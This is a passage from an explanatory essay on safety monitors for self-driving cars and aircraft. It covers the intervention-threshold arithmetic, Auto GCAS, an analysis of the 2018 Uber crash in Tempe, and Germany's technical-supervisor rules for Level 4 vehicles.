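Mobileye claims that a car which keeps these distances and responds properly will never cause an accident. Such a car can still be in one, because other drivers can run into it. The claim also assumes that the car measures the gap correctly. If the sensors measure 30 metres when the gap is 20, the car passes the test and may still hit the car in front.

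Keeping to the limit can also be unpleasant. If another car merges into a 25-metre gap and leaves 12 metres, the formula requires braking at once, even when a human driver would ease off and let the gap grow. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared RSS with other safety designs in simulated traffic. The RSS interventions required braking at 8 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop. In every test where an object stayed in front of the car, RSS also failed to keep the car in operation. The Safety Shell design with three separate channels braked that hard in only one test, and only at speeds above 10 metres per second. These results come from the inventors of a competing design, but they show that the choice of response matters as well as the choice of limit.

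### When a checker should act

Whether an intervention is worthwhile depends on how likely the danger is to be real and on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is real once the checker has raised an alarm. Let B be the harm that a right intervention averts, and C the cost of a false one, in the same units. Intervening then has an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. The checker should act when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

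p > C/(C + B)

If B and C are equal, the checker should act only when danger is more likely than not. For cars the threshold is far lower, because a crash is usually much worse than a needless stop. But p may also be far lower than the checker's quality would suggest, because real dangers are rare.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that danger is present in 1 of every 100,000 decisions, and that the checker detects 99 per cent of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of safe cases. In 10 million decisions, it detects 99 of the 100 real dangers and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99/(99 + 10,000), or about 0.98 per cent, of its alarms are therefore correct, despite its low error rates.

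Suppose the checker's only response is a hard stop, with C = 1 and B = 100. The threshold is 1/101, or 0.99 per cent, and the hard stop just fails the test. Suppose instead that the checker slows the car down. This averts less harm when the danger is real, so let B be 60, but a needless slowdown bothers people much less than a needless stop, so let C be 0.1. The threshold is then 0.1/60.1, or 0.17 per cent, so the same alarm easily justifies slowing down even though it doesn't justify a hard stop.

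The hard stop fails so narrowly that a small change in the invented numbers would reverse the result. Reducing false alarms would raise p more than detecting more dangers. Detecting every danger, instead of 99 per cent, would raise p only to the threshold, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 1.9 per cent. People in the car would also notice the false alarms. If the car makes one decision every second, a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent means one about every 17 minutes, while a real danger comes along once in 28 hours of driving.

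A designer can let the checker slow the car on weak evidence but stop it only on strong evidence. Slowing down also gives the car time to collect more sensor data. Hobbs and colleagues describe methods that change a command only as much as safety requires, instead of handing control of the car to a backup. Nuclear power stations give different levels of authority to separate systems. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that keeps it within safe bounds while it continues to operate, and a shutdown system that stops it. Shutting down a reactor is disruptive and expensive, and the limitation system makes shutdowns less frequent.

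Someone has to set the values of B and C, and the people affected have different interests. When a robotaxi stops, the passenger and the driver behind suffer most if the stop was false, while the pedestrian gains most if it was right. Passengers rate their rides and complain when a car jerks, but a pedestrian who risked nothing worse than a fright has no customer account through which to give feedback. A developer that learned mainly from its customers could easily set C too high and B too low without intending any harm.

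### Emergency brakes and fighter jets

Automatic emergency braking is the checker that most drivers have encountered. A rule that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration finalized in 2024 requires it to be standard on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

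Evidence about false activations is harder to interpret. Complaints like those the Etzionis cited show that cars sometimes brake for no good reason, but they don't show how often. They also leave out most correct activations, since few people write to a regulator about a brake that worked. Measuring how often false activations happen would require the distance driven, the number of activations and a way to tell correct activations from false ones. Without these figures, nobody can tell which side of C/(C + B) a given system falls on.

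Making a brake more sensitive also makes it less selective. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* reports Mobileye's calculation for a car with a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If any one of the three can trigger braking on its own, the probability of unnecessary braking triples. In the invented example, this would lower p to about 0.33 per cent, which is still high enough for slowing down but well below the level required for a hard stop.

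The US Air Force has better evidence from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in its F-16 fighters. The system takes over when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

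Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in the Air Force's magazine Airman, explains how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works. The system predicts the aircraft's path from its satellite position and compares the path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it first warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, starts a climb at five times the force of gravity and then gives control back. The pilot can override it, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

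The system has three requirements, in order of priority. First, it must do no harm, which means it may not endanger the aircraft or pilot or exceed their limits. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, close formation or combat. Third, it must prevent collisions. The first two take priority because pilots have to be willing to leave the system on, even though a system that never did anything would satisfy both.

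In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration on fitting the system to small civilian aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) found that operators often ignore or disable collision warnings that go off too readily. Developers also disable safety systems, as Uber did with the emergency braking on its test cars.

LeClair and colleagues call an alert a nuisance when the system is working as designed but the alert is inappropriate or unnecessary at that moment, and the pilot can remain safe without acting. They do not count an activation as a nuisance if it could lead to disaster unless the pilot steps in, because the system has then created a danger where there was none. They want a manual disconnect for both cases. The same distinction applies to cars. Slowing a taxi on an empty street for no reason is a nuisance,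 but stopping it suddenly on a motorway with a lorry close behind creates a new hazard.

The more strongly a system can respond, the longer it can wait. A fighter can pull up so sharply that Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment, when few pilots still have a good reason to be where they are. The autopilots of small aircraft generally command less than twice the force of gravity, so a civilian version would have to act earlier and would intervene unnecessarily more often. In early tests totaling 53 flights and about 61 hours, LeClair and colleagues found that considering several escape routes instead of one may reduce this problem.

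Lockheed Martin credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with 12 saves since late 2014, involving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, perhaps because it is older. Both organisations helped to develop the system, but when a pilot is unconscious in a diving aircraft, there is little doubt that he would have crashed without it. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. Before the Air Force adopted it, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. This is strong evidence that the manoeuvre works, but weaker evidence about how often the system interrupts a pilot who knows what he is doing.

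The Air Force, which owns and operates the aircraft, took a long time to decide to install the system. The software worked by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of an analysis of accidents. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force colonel who was a pilot and a physician, reviewed that analysis and found that it counted accidents without accounting for hours flown. After he obtained the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who had reacted too slowly or could not react at all. The first F-16s with the system entered service about eleven years later.

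An override makes more sense for an F-16 pilot than for the Etzionis' drunk passenger. The pilot has training, sits at the controls and will probably die if he is wrong, whereas a taxi passenger may have no training, and the person at risk may be somebody on the pavement. If the pilot is unconscious, he cannot use the override, so the system still intervenes. A disoriented pilot who thinks he is climbing might overrule the system by mistake, and allowing an override means accepting that risk.

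### When the checker makes the same mistake

Auto GCAS has another advantage over a checker in a car. It and the pilot get their information in different ways, so one can fail while the other works. Whatever made the student pass out had no effect on the terrain map. A car's checker has to perceive pedestrians, because they move and a map will not show where they are. If it uses the same sensors and software as the driving system, it can miss whatever the driving system misses.

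Bloomfield and Rushby object to several proposals for safety programs in self-driving cars because the programs check a planned action against a world model, the car's current record of where everything is. If the perception software fails to detect a pedestrian, the model omits her, and the checker can approve a path that hits her. This can happen even if engineers have carefully verified the checker's rules.

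Waymo describes its validation layer as independent, but it is unclear how independent it is. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that a single foundation model, a large neural network that serves many purposes, produces both paths for the car and signals for checking those paths. The onboard software mirrors that model. The layer may also have other sources of information, and Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar and radar. But if the layer applies separate rules to the same perception that the driving software uses, it is only partly independent.

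Mobileye answers the objection by building the perception system twice. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two completely separate self-driving systems, one that uses only cameras and one that uses radar and lidar. Mobileye argues that the probability that both miss an important object is then the product of their separate probabilities. If each system misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 times, both would miss her once in 100 million.

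This multiplication is right only if the failures are independent. Suppose one in a hundred of the camera system's misses happens in conditions that make the radar and lidar system fail too. Both systems then fail together once in a million times, a hundred times the rate that multiplying gives. Bloomfield and Rushby call the simple multiplication naive. Some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, and testing can't confirm that two systems fail independently, for much the same reason that nobody can test for a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian under a robotaxi, and doubt that any developer's training data included such an event.

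Independence matters as much for false alarms. In the invented example, a second checker with the same error rates could be added, and both would have to detect a danger before the car makes a hard stop. If the second checker's errors are independent, it confirms 98 of the 99 real dangers but only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. The probability that the danger is real then rises from 0.98 per cent to about 91 per cent, which clearly justifies a hard stop. If the second checker uses the same camera and makes the same errors, it confirms all 10,000 false alarms, and the probability stays at 0.98 per cent.

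Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers of protection like those in a nuclear power station. AI would drive the car, a different AI system would watch for danger and intervene mildly, and the last layer would be a conventional emergency brake that engineers can verify. The brake would be crude, but the other layers would make it act so rarely that people might tolerate it. It would not cover everything, since not every hazard is straight ahead and braking is not always the right response. They also point out that one can sometimes change the task, for example by running a shuttle bus on its own track, where it does not have to recognise cyclists.

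The developer can best find out how often the driving software and its checker fail together, because it has records from the whole fleet. A buyer can see that the car has two systems, and an assessor can read how the company designed them, but neither can tell whether the design has worked without records of the times both systems missed the same thing.

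## Uber's test car in Tempe, where the developer switched monitors off

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo driven by Uber's software struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. She died at the scene. The car had come from the factory with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed, but she was looking down towards her phone.

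The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not assign legal blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records and videos. Several monitors might have prevented it. Volvo designed the factory brake, but Uber decided when it ran. Uber's engineers wrote an emergency manoeuvre into the driving software and set its limits. Uber's managers decided how many people sat in each test car, what they did and how often anyone checked on them. Arizona could have attached conditions to the tests but attached almost none.

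### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, and the software had been driving for 19 minutes. The road had street lights and a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. There was no crosswalk where Herzberg walked out from the median, on the car's left.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
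| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
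| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; steering round her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

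The car slowed slightly before the impact because it was going to turn right at the next junction, not because of Herzberg. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, which would have taken about 2.1 seconds from 44 miles an hour. But it never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the object's class and past positions, and it discarded those positions each time the class changed. It then predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road.

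Uber had not included crossing the road outside a crosswalk among the goals its software could assign to a pedestrian. The software could predict such a crossing only from the movement of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian. Yet Uber knew that people cross this way. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained the operators with motorised dummies that moved like pedestrians.

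### A second's delay

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then held back all emergency braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During this second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

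If the hazard was still there afterwards, the software braked up to its limits only if that would avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking harder would have made the crash less severe.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because of false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. Software under development makes many mistakes, so Uber had grounds for thinking that many alarms were false. It also had grounds for thinking that acting on a false alarm could do harm. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, though the record doesn't show how many of these followed a needless stop. Frequent false alarms and the harm they can do are both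 reasons to set a higher threshold for a checker's intervention. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable.

Uber may also have had commercial reasons. Streetsblog California (2018) relayed a report by the journalist Timothy Lee that Uber was hurrying to offer paid rides in Arizona by the end of the year, and passengers dislike sudden braking. It also relayed a claim from two anonymous sources that Uber had made its emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects.

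Uber's decision that the car should not brake for a crash it could no longer avoid is harder to defend. Uber disregarded the benefit of hitting someone at a lower speed, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive an impact at 20 miles an hour than one at 40.

Removing the delay alone would have done little good, because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. At the limit of 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, longer than the roughly 1.23 seconds left. As a rough estimate, braking at once would have lowered the speed by ½ × 5 × 1.23², or about 3.8 metres per second, and the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 miles an hour instead of 39. Uber later raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed, and the same calculation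 with that limit gives an impact at about 23 miles an hour.

The emergency manoeuvre also depended on the classifications that had already failed. It began only 1.2 seconds before impact because until then the software had predicted either no collision or one it could steer around. Bloomfield and Rushby's objection to checkers that share a world model with the driving software applies here.

### The brake that Volvo had installed

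Volvo's system, City Safety, used its own radar and camera rather than that world model. It warned the driver of a likely collision and braked if the driver did not respond. Uber switched City Safety off and kept the safeguard that relied on Uber's own perception software.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Volvo gave Uber access to its driver assistance systems so that they would switch off automatically when Uber's software was engaged. Both companies told investigators that Volvo's systems and Uber's could not run together. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between braking commands if both systems sent them. Federal standards did not require automatic emergency braking, so Uber did not violate them by turning it off.

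These were real problems, because a brake that responds to another system's radar signals could cause the false stops that Uber was trying to prevent. But engineers could solve them. When Uber resumed road tests nine months after the crash, it had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system would take priority in which circumstances. Uber could have done this before it tested at 45 miles an hour among pedestrians, though it would have taken time and probably cost money.

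After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did nothing, the simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car could avoid her without stopping.

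Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. City Safety's stated speed range for pedestrians and cyclists also ended at 43 miles an hour, and the car was going just over that speed when the brake would have acted. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with the same model of car, the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that City Safety might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, which seems a fair reading of both sets of tests.

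### One person as the only backstop

With Volvo's automatic braking off and Uber's own braking held back, only Vasquez could stop the car in time. Uber required her to watch the road and the software, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to note unusual events on a tablet.

Until the autumn of 2017, two people shared this work. One sat ready to take over while the other made notes on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet, which made note-taking simpler, and removed the second person. It told investigators that this let it put more test cars on the road. Other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people per car (Fortune, 2019). The remaining Uber operator had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. She also no longer had a colleague who might have spotted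 the danger or told her to put her phone away.

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and Vasquez spent 34 per cent of that time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. On the first lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

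Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show she had not touched it for 19 minutes. She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). But in a test four nights later, a police officer driving the same car slowly could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to brake, and would probably have avoided her or hit her at a lower speed.

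It is hard to stay attentive in a car that drives itself well. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB cites studies of factory controls, air traffic control and aviation in which people who supervised a machine gradually stopped checking it properly, an effect known as automation complacency. They noticed failures less often when failures were rare. As the driving software improves, the person watching it tends to become a worse monitor, unless something else keeps their attention on the road. Uber's cars did nothing to keep operators attentive, and no chime sounded when they looked away. The first alert Vasquez received about Herzberg came 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber later acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job was, Streetsblog USA reported.

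### Supervisors who did not watch, and a state that did not ask

Uber could have found out what its operators were doing, because every test car had a camera pointed at the driver's seat. On the scale of intervention authority, this monitor could only record, so it was useful only if somebody watched the recordings. Supervisors rarely watched them, and usually only after someone had reported a possible offence. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators.

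Uber made few checks on its operators, but the results gave it reason to make more. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. If her behaviour on the night of the crash was typical, reviewing a few minutes of video would have revealed the problem.

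Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no background in that field. The part of the company that decided to run more cars with fewer people in each was therefore also responsible for assessing the risks of that decision.

Arizona had left these choices to Uber. A 2015 executive order allowed companies to test self-driving cars as long as someone, in the car or elsewhere, could direct the vehicle if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it did not have to submit one. California already required a permit, which included training for operators. A permit requirement might not have changed Uber's plans, but an official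 could have asked who would brake if the operator looked away, and might have drawn attention to how little monitoring was left.

The governor suspended Uber's testing on 26 March, eight days after the crash and a week after Uber had stopped voluntarily. The state could take the cars off the road, but it had no regular source of information that might have led it to do so earlier. When the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, other developers could still test in Arizona just as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that the state require developers to submit an application with a plan for handling inattentive operators, and have experts review the application. It also criticised the federal road safety regulator, which only invited developers to submit safety assessments and did not evaluate them. Sixteen companies had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.

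### What Uber changed

Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. Volvo's warning and emergency brake now stayed on. Uber had removed the one-second delay, and its software braked hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. The software also kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

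Each car again carried two operators. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also set up a safety department independent of the teams that developed and tested the software. According to the NTSB, Uber had planned some of the technical and operational changes before the crash.

Uber said that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. This is encouraging but does little to settle the original dispute, because Uber had feared false alarms at 45 miles an hour and was now driving at 25 or less. Uber also simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of its software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong, so the result is better evidence that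 they had fixed this failure than that they had found others like it.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB said the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone was distracting her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine as contributing factors. In a separate statement, the agency's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

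In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to this ranking. He thinks the NTSB was right to say that dozens of uneventful trips had worn down Vasquez's vigilance, but finds it inexplicable that the agency then named her as the probable cause and Uber as a mere contributor. He has a point, because if most people in her seat would eventually stop watching, replacing her does not remove the danger. But starting a television programme before a drive, which Uber's rules forbade, is more deliberate than a wandering mind.

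Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they asked another county to decide on criminal charges. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office gave no further reasons. Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

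Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the human operator closest to it can absorb the moral and legal responsibility, despite having had little control over what the system did. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

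The idea fits Vasquez only partly. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and enough time to use them, so she had some control. But Uber had decided to switch off Volvo's automatic braking, delay its own, leave her without a warning and take away her colleague, and each decision made her attention more important. The Etzionis would have left such decisions to the builder, who has to answer for them. Uber answered for the crash with a settlement and a suspended test programme, but no prosecutor asked a court to judge the decisions that had left Vasquez as the only safeguard.

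Suppose instead that Vasquez had never touched her phone, and had looked down for three seconds to record a stopped school bus on the tablet, as Uber asked its operators to do. If Herzberg had stepped into the lane at that moment, the car might still have hit her. Vasquez would have been doing her job, but she would also have been the last person who could have braked. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post by the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in that position to respond instantly. It clearly isn't reasonable to expect this of an operator who has looked away because her employer told her to.

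## Germany's technical supervisor, a duty placed on the vehicle's owner

German law does not expect anyone to watch a driverless car the way Uber expected Vasquez to watch hers. In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act so that Level 4 cars, which need nobody ready to take the wheel, could enter regular service. The new sections 1d to 1l, usually called the Autonomous Driving Act, require a person known as the technical supervisor, who can stop the car and approve manoeuvres that it may not choose alone. The owner has to provide this person. (The German word is *Halter*, the keeper of a vehicle, who need not hold the legal title to it.)

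The federal transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr) added the details in a 2022 ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV). The manufacturer applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) for an operating permit for the car. The owner then maps the streets where the car will run and asks the responsible state authority to approve them. For approval, the owner must show that someone can switch off the automated driving and release manoeuvres anywhere in the area at any time. If that stops being true, the authority must withdraw its approval.

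### Who may supervise

The technical supervisor must be a natural person, not a company. A qualified owner can do the job, and any other owner must appoint someone qualified. The supervisor needs a degree in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, or a state technician's certificate in one of these fields. She also needs a driving licence for the vehicle's class, a course from the manufacturer, and a clean enough record, with no more than three penalty points.

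If the owner agrees, the technical supervisor can use helpers who have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. They need no degree, but the manufacturer must train them at least once a year, and the training ends with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. One engineer can therefore head a control room, and the ordinance's rules on supervisors set no limit on how many cars she may be responsible for.

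So the owner chooses the supervisor, but only from people whom the manufacturer has trained and whose papers the authority has checked. The rules don't require the supervisor to be independent of the manufacturer. A city transport company that buys driverless shuttle buses could apparently appoint one of the manufacturer's engineers. The manufacturer would then in practice supervise its own software, while the transport company remained responsible as owner.

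### A shuttle behind a delivery van

Suppose one of these shuttles comes up behind a parked delivery van and can pass it only by illegally crossing a solid white line. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, explains that the Act does not let the shuttle break the law on its own decision. The shuttle must enter a minimal risk condition by stopping in the safest place it can find and switching on its hazard lights. It must then alert the supervisor, propose a manoeuvre and send her the data she needs to judge it.

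The supervisor must also contact the passengers at once, according to the bill that became the Act, the federal government (Bundesregierung)'s *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). Under the ordinance, she must find out and record why the shuttle stopped, and whether it had to, before she lets it set off again. If the pictures show that the oncoming lane is clear, she approves the manoeuvre. The law thus appears to let a person approve something that the software may not decide alone, such as crossing the line.

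Her release permits the shuttle to move, but the software does the driving and must still check the road. If a cyclist appears from behind the van just after the release, the shuttle has to stay where it is. The supervisor can also suggest a manoeuvre, such as turning into a side street, but the shuttle must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone. On the scale of intervention authority, she and the software can each block a manoeuvre. A careless release is therefore less dangerous than a careless turn of a steering wheel. However, if either the supervisor or the software is overcautious, passengers can be left waiting behind the van.

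If the pictures are too dark to judge, the technical supervisor has no duty to approve the manoeuvre, and the shuttle stays where it is. If the stopped shuttle endangers traffic, it must leave the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the recorded driving data.

If the shuttle instead stopped because of a defect, the supervisor must take over the driving manually until someone has repaired it. The ordinance allows her to steer by remote control only at walking pace and from no more than six metres away. To go faster, she needs a driver's seat in the vehicle. So someone has to travel to the shuttle, which may take a while in a large operating area.

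### Stopping the car, and driving it from a distance

The supervisor can also deactivate the automated driving at any time while the shuttle is moving. The shuttle then brings itself to a minimal risk condition. The government's bill gave this power to the supervisor alone, but the Act gives it to the passengers as well. The Etzionis' drunk passenger and the woman whose husband is having a heart attack could therefore both stop a German shuttle, but neither could make it speed.

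The supervisor does not have to watch constantly. The Act requires a car that can operate without permanent monitoring, and under the ordinance it is expected to need her only in exceptional situations. This avoids the long, uneventful watching that made Vasquez's job so hard. When the supervisor answers an alert, she knows nothing about the scene beforehand, but the shuttle has usually already stopped, so she has time to look.

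German law also allows one person to supervise many vehicles. Suppose a company runs 100 shuttles for 18 hours a day, each asks for help twice a day, and each request takes five minutes. That makes 1,000 minutes of work in a 1,080-minute day, which one person could handle only by working almost without a break. But the requests won't arrive evenly. If a street festival blocks ten shuttles at once, the last of them waits 45 minutes before the supervisor looks at it. The number of helpers matters more here than the supervisor's degree, and the owner decides how many to hire.

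Germany has a separate ordinance for remote driving, the Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung of July 2025. According to the research service, which still treated the ordinance as current law in May 2026, it permits technology that lets a person elsewhere take control of a vehicle. That person is a driver, whereas the technical supervisor is closer to Waymo's remote assistants in the United States, who advise but do not drive.

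Remote drivers and technical supervisors need different rules because a slow connection is more dangerous for a remote driver. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about seven metres in half a second, so a remote driver whose picture arrives that late may brake seven metres too late. The same delay is less dangerous for a technical supervisor because the shuttle is standing still and checks the road again before it moves.

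### Who builds the link, who staffs it and who pays

The Bundesregierung bill requires the manufacturer to show that the radio link is secure enough for driverless operation and that the car's electronics are safe from attack for as long as the car is in use. The manufacturer must also write an operating manual, offer training, and formally declare that the car meets the Act's technical requirements. One requirement is that the car enter a minimal risk condition if the link breaks or somebody gains unauthorised access to it.

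The owner provides the staff, rooms and computers at the other end of the link. The owner must also have each vehicle checked every day, starting with a test drive, and fully inspected every 90 days. Under the bill, the owner stores data when the supervisor intervenes, when there is an accident or a near miss, and on some other occasions, and gives it to the authorities when they need it.

Most of the cost therefore falls on the owner. In 2021 the government estimated that its rules would cost commercial owners about 10.5 million euros a year and manufacturers about 300,000. The estimate covers all their duties, not only supervision, and the government made it before anyone in Germany had run such a service, so it is a rough guide at best.

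Suppose the supervisor releases the manoeuvre and the shuttle hits a cyclist while passing the van. The owner is liable even if nobody did anything wrong. Force majeure is an exception, but a software fault does not normally count as force majeure. The owner must have insurance, and the cyclist can claim directly from the insurer. The maximum for personal injury is ten million euros, twice the usual limit.

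The supervisor is liable only if she breached her duties negligently or deliberately, for example by releasing the manoeuvre without looking at the pictures. German law presumes that a driver was at fault until he shows otherwise, but does not presume this of a technical supervisor. She is less likely than Vasquez to become a moral crumple zone, at least where compensation is concerned. The manufacturer is liable if a defect caused the crash. A defect may well have caused this one, because the shuttle should have detected the cyclist and stayed still.

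This arrangement serves the cyclist well, because he can get compensation without knowing whose mistake caused the crash. It does less to prevent future crashes, because the owner and the insurer pay first and neither can repair the software. The insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, which would give the manufacturer a reason to improve the software. But the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that such claims often fail, because software defects are hard to prove and claimants have limited access to the data.

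A new European directive on product liability may improve this. It expressly treats software as a product and is meant to ease the burden of proof where technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to show. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into their own law.

### The dispute over reform

On 27 April 2026, nearly five years after the Act, the KBA told the research service that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. It had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions. For tests of driverless cars, the ordinance requires a technical supervisor to be on the spot and monitor the vehicle constantly, which is closer to Vasquez's job than to the supervisor's job under the Act. Germany therefore has no record of how well an engineer in an office supervises a fleet, or of how often shuttles would contact her.

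Bitkom, a German association of digital companies, thinks the rules are part of the reason. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (February 2026), it asks the government to let a legal person, such as a company, be the technical supervisor. It argues that an organisation with clearly assigned roles could handle larger fleets and would fit international practice. Britain's law, for instance, provides for licensed operators.

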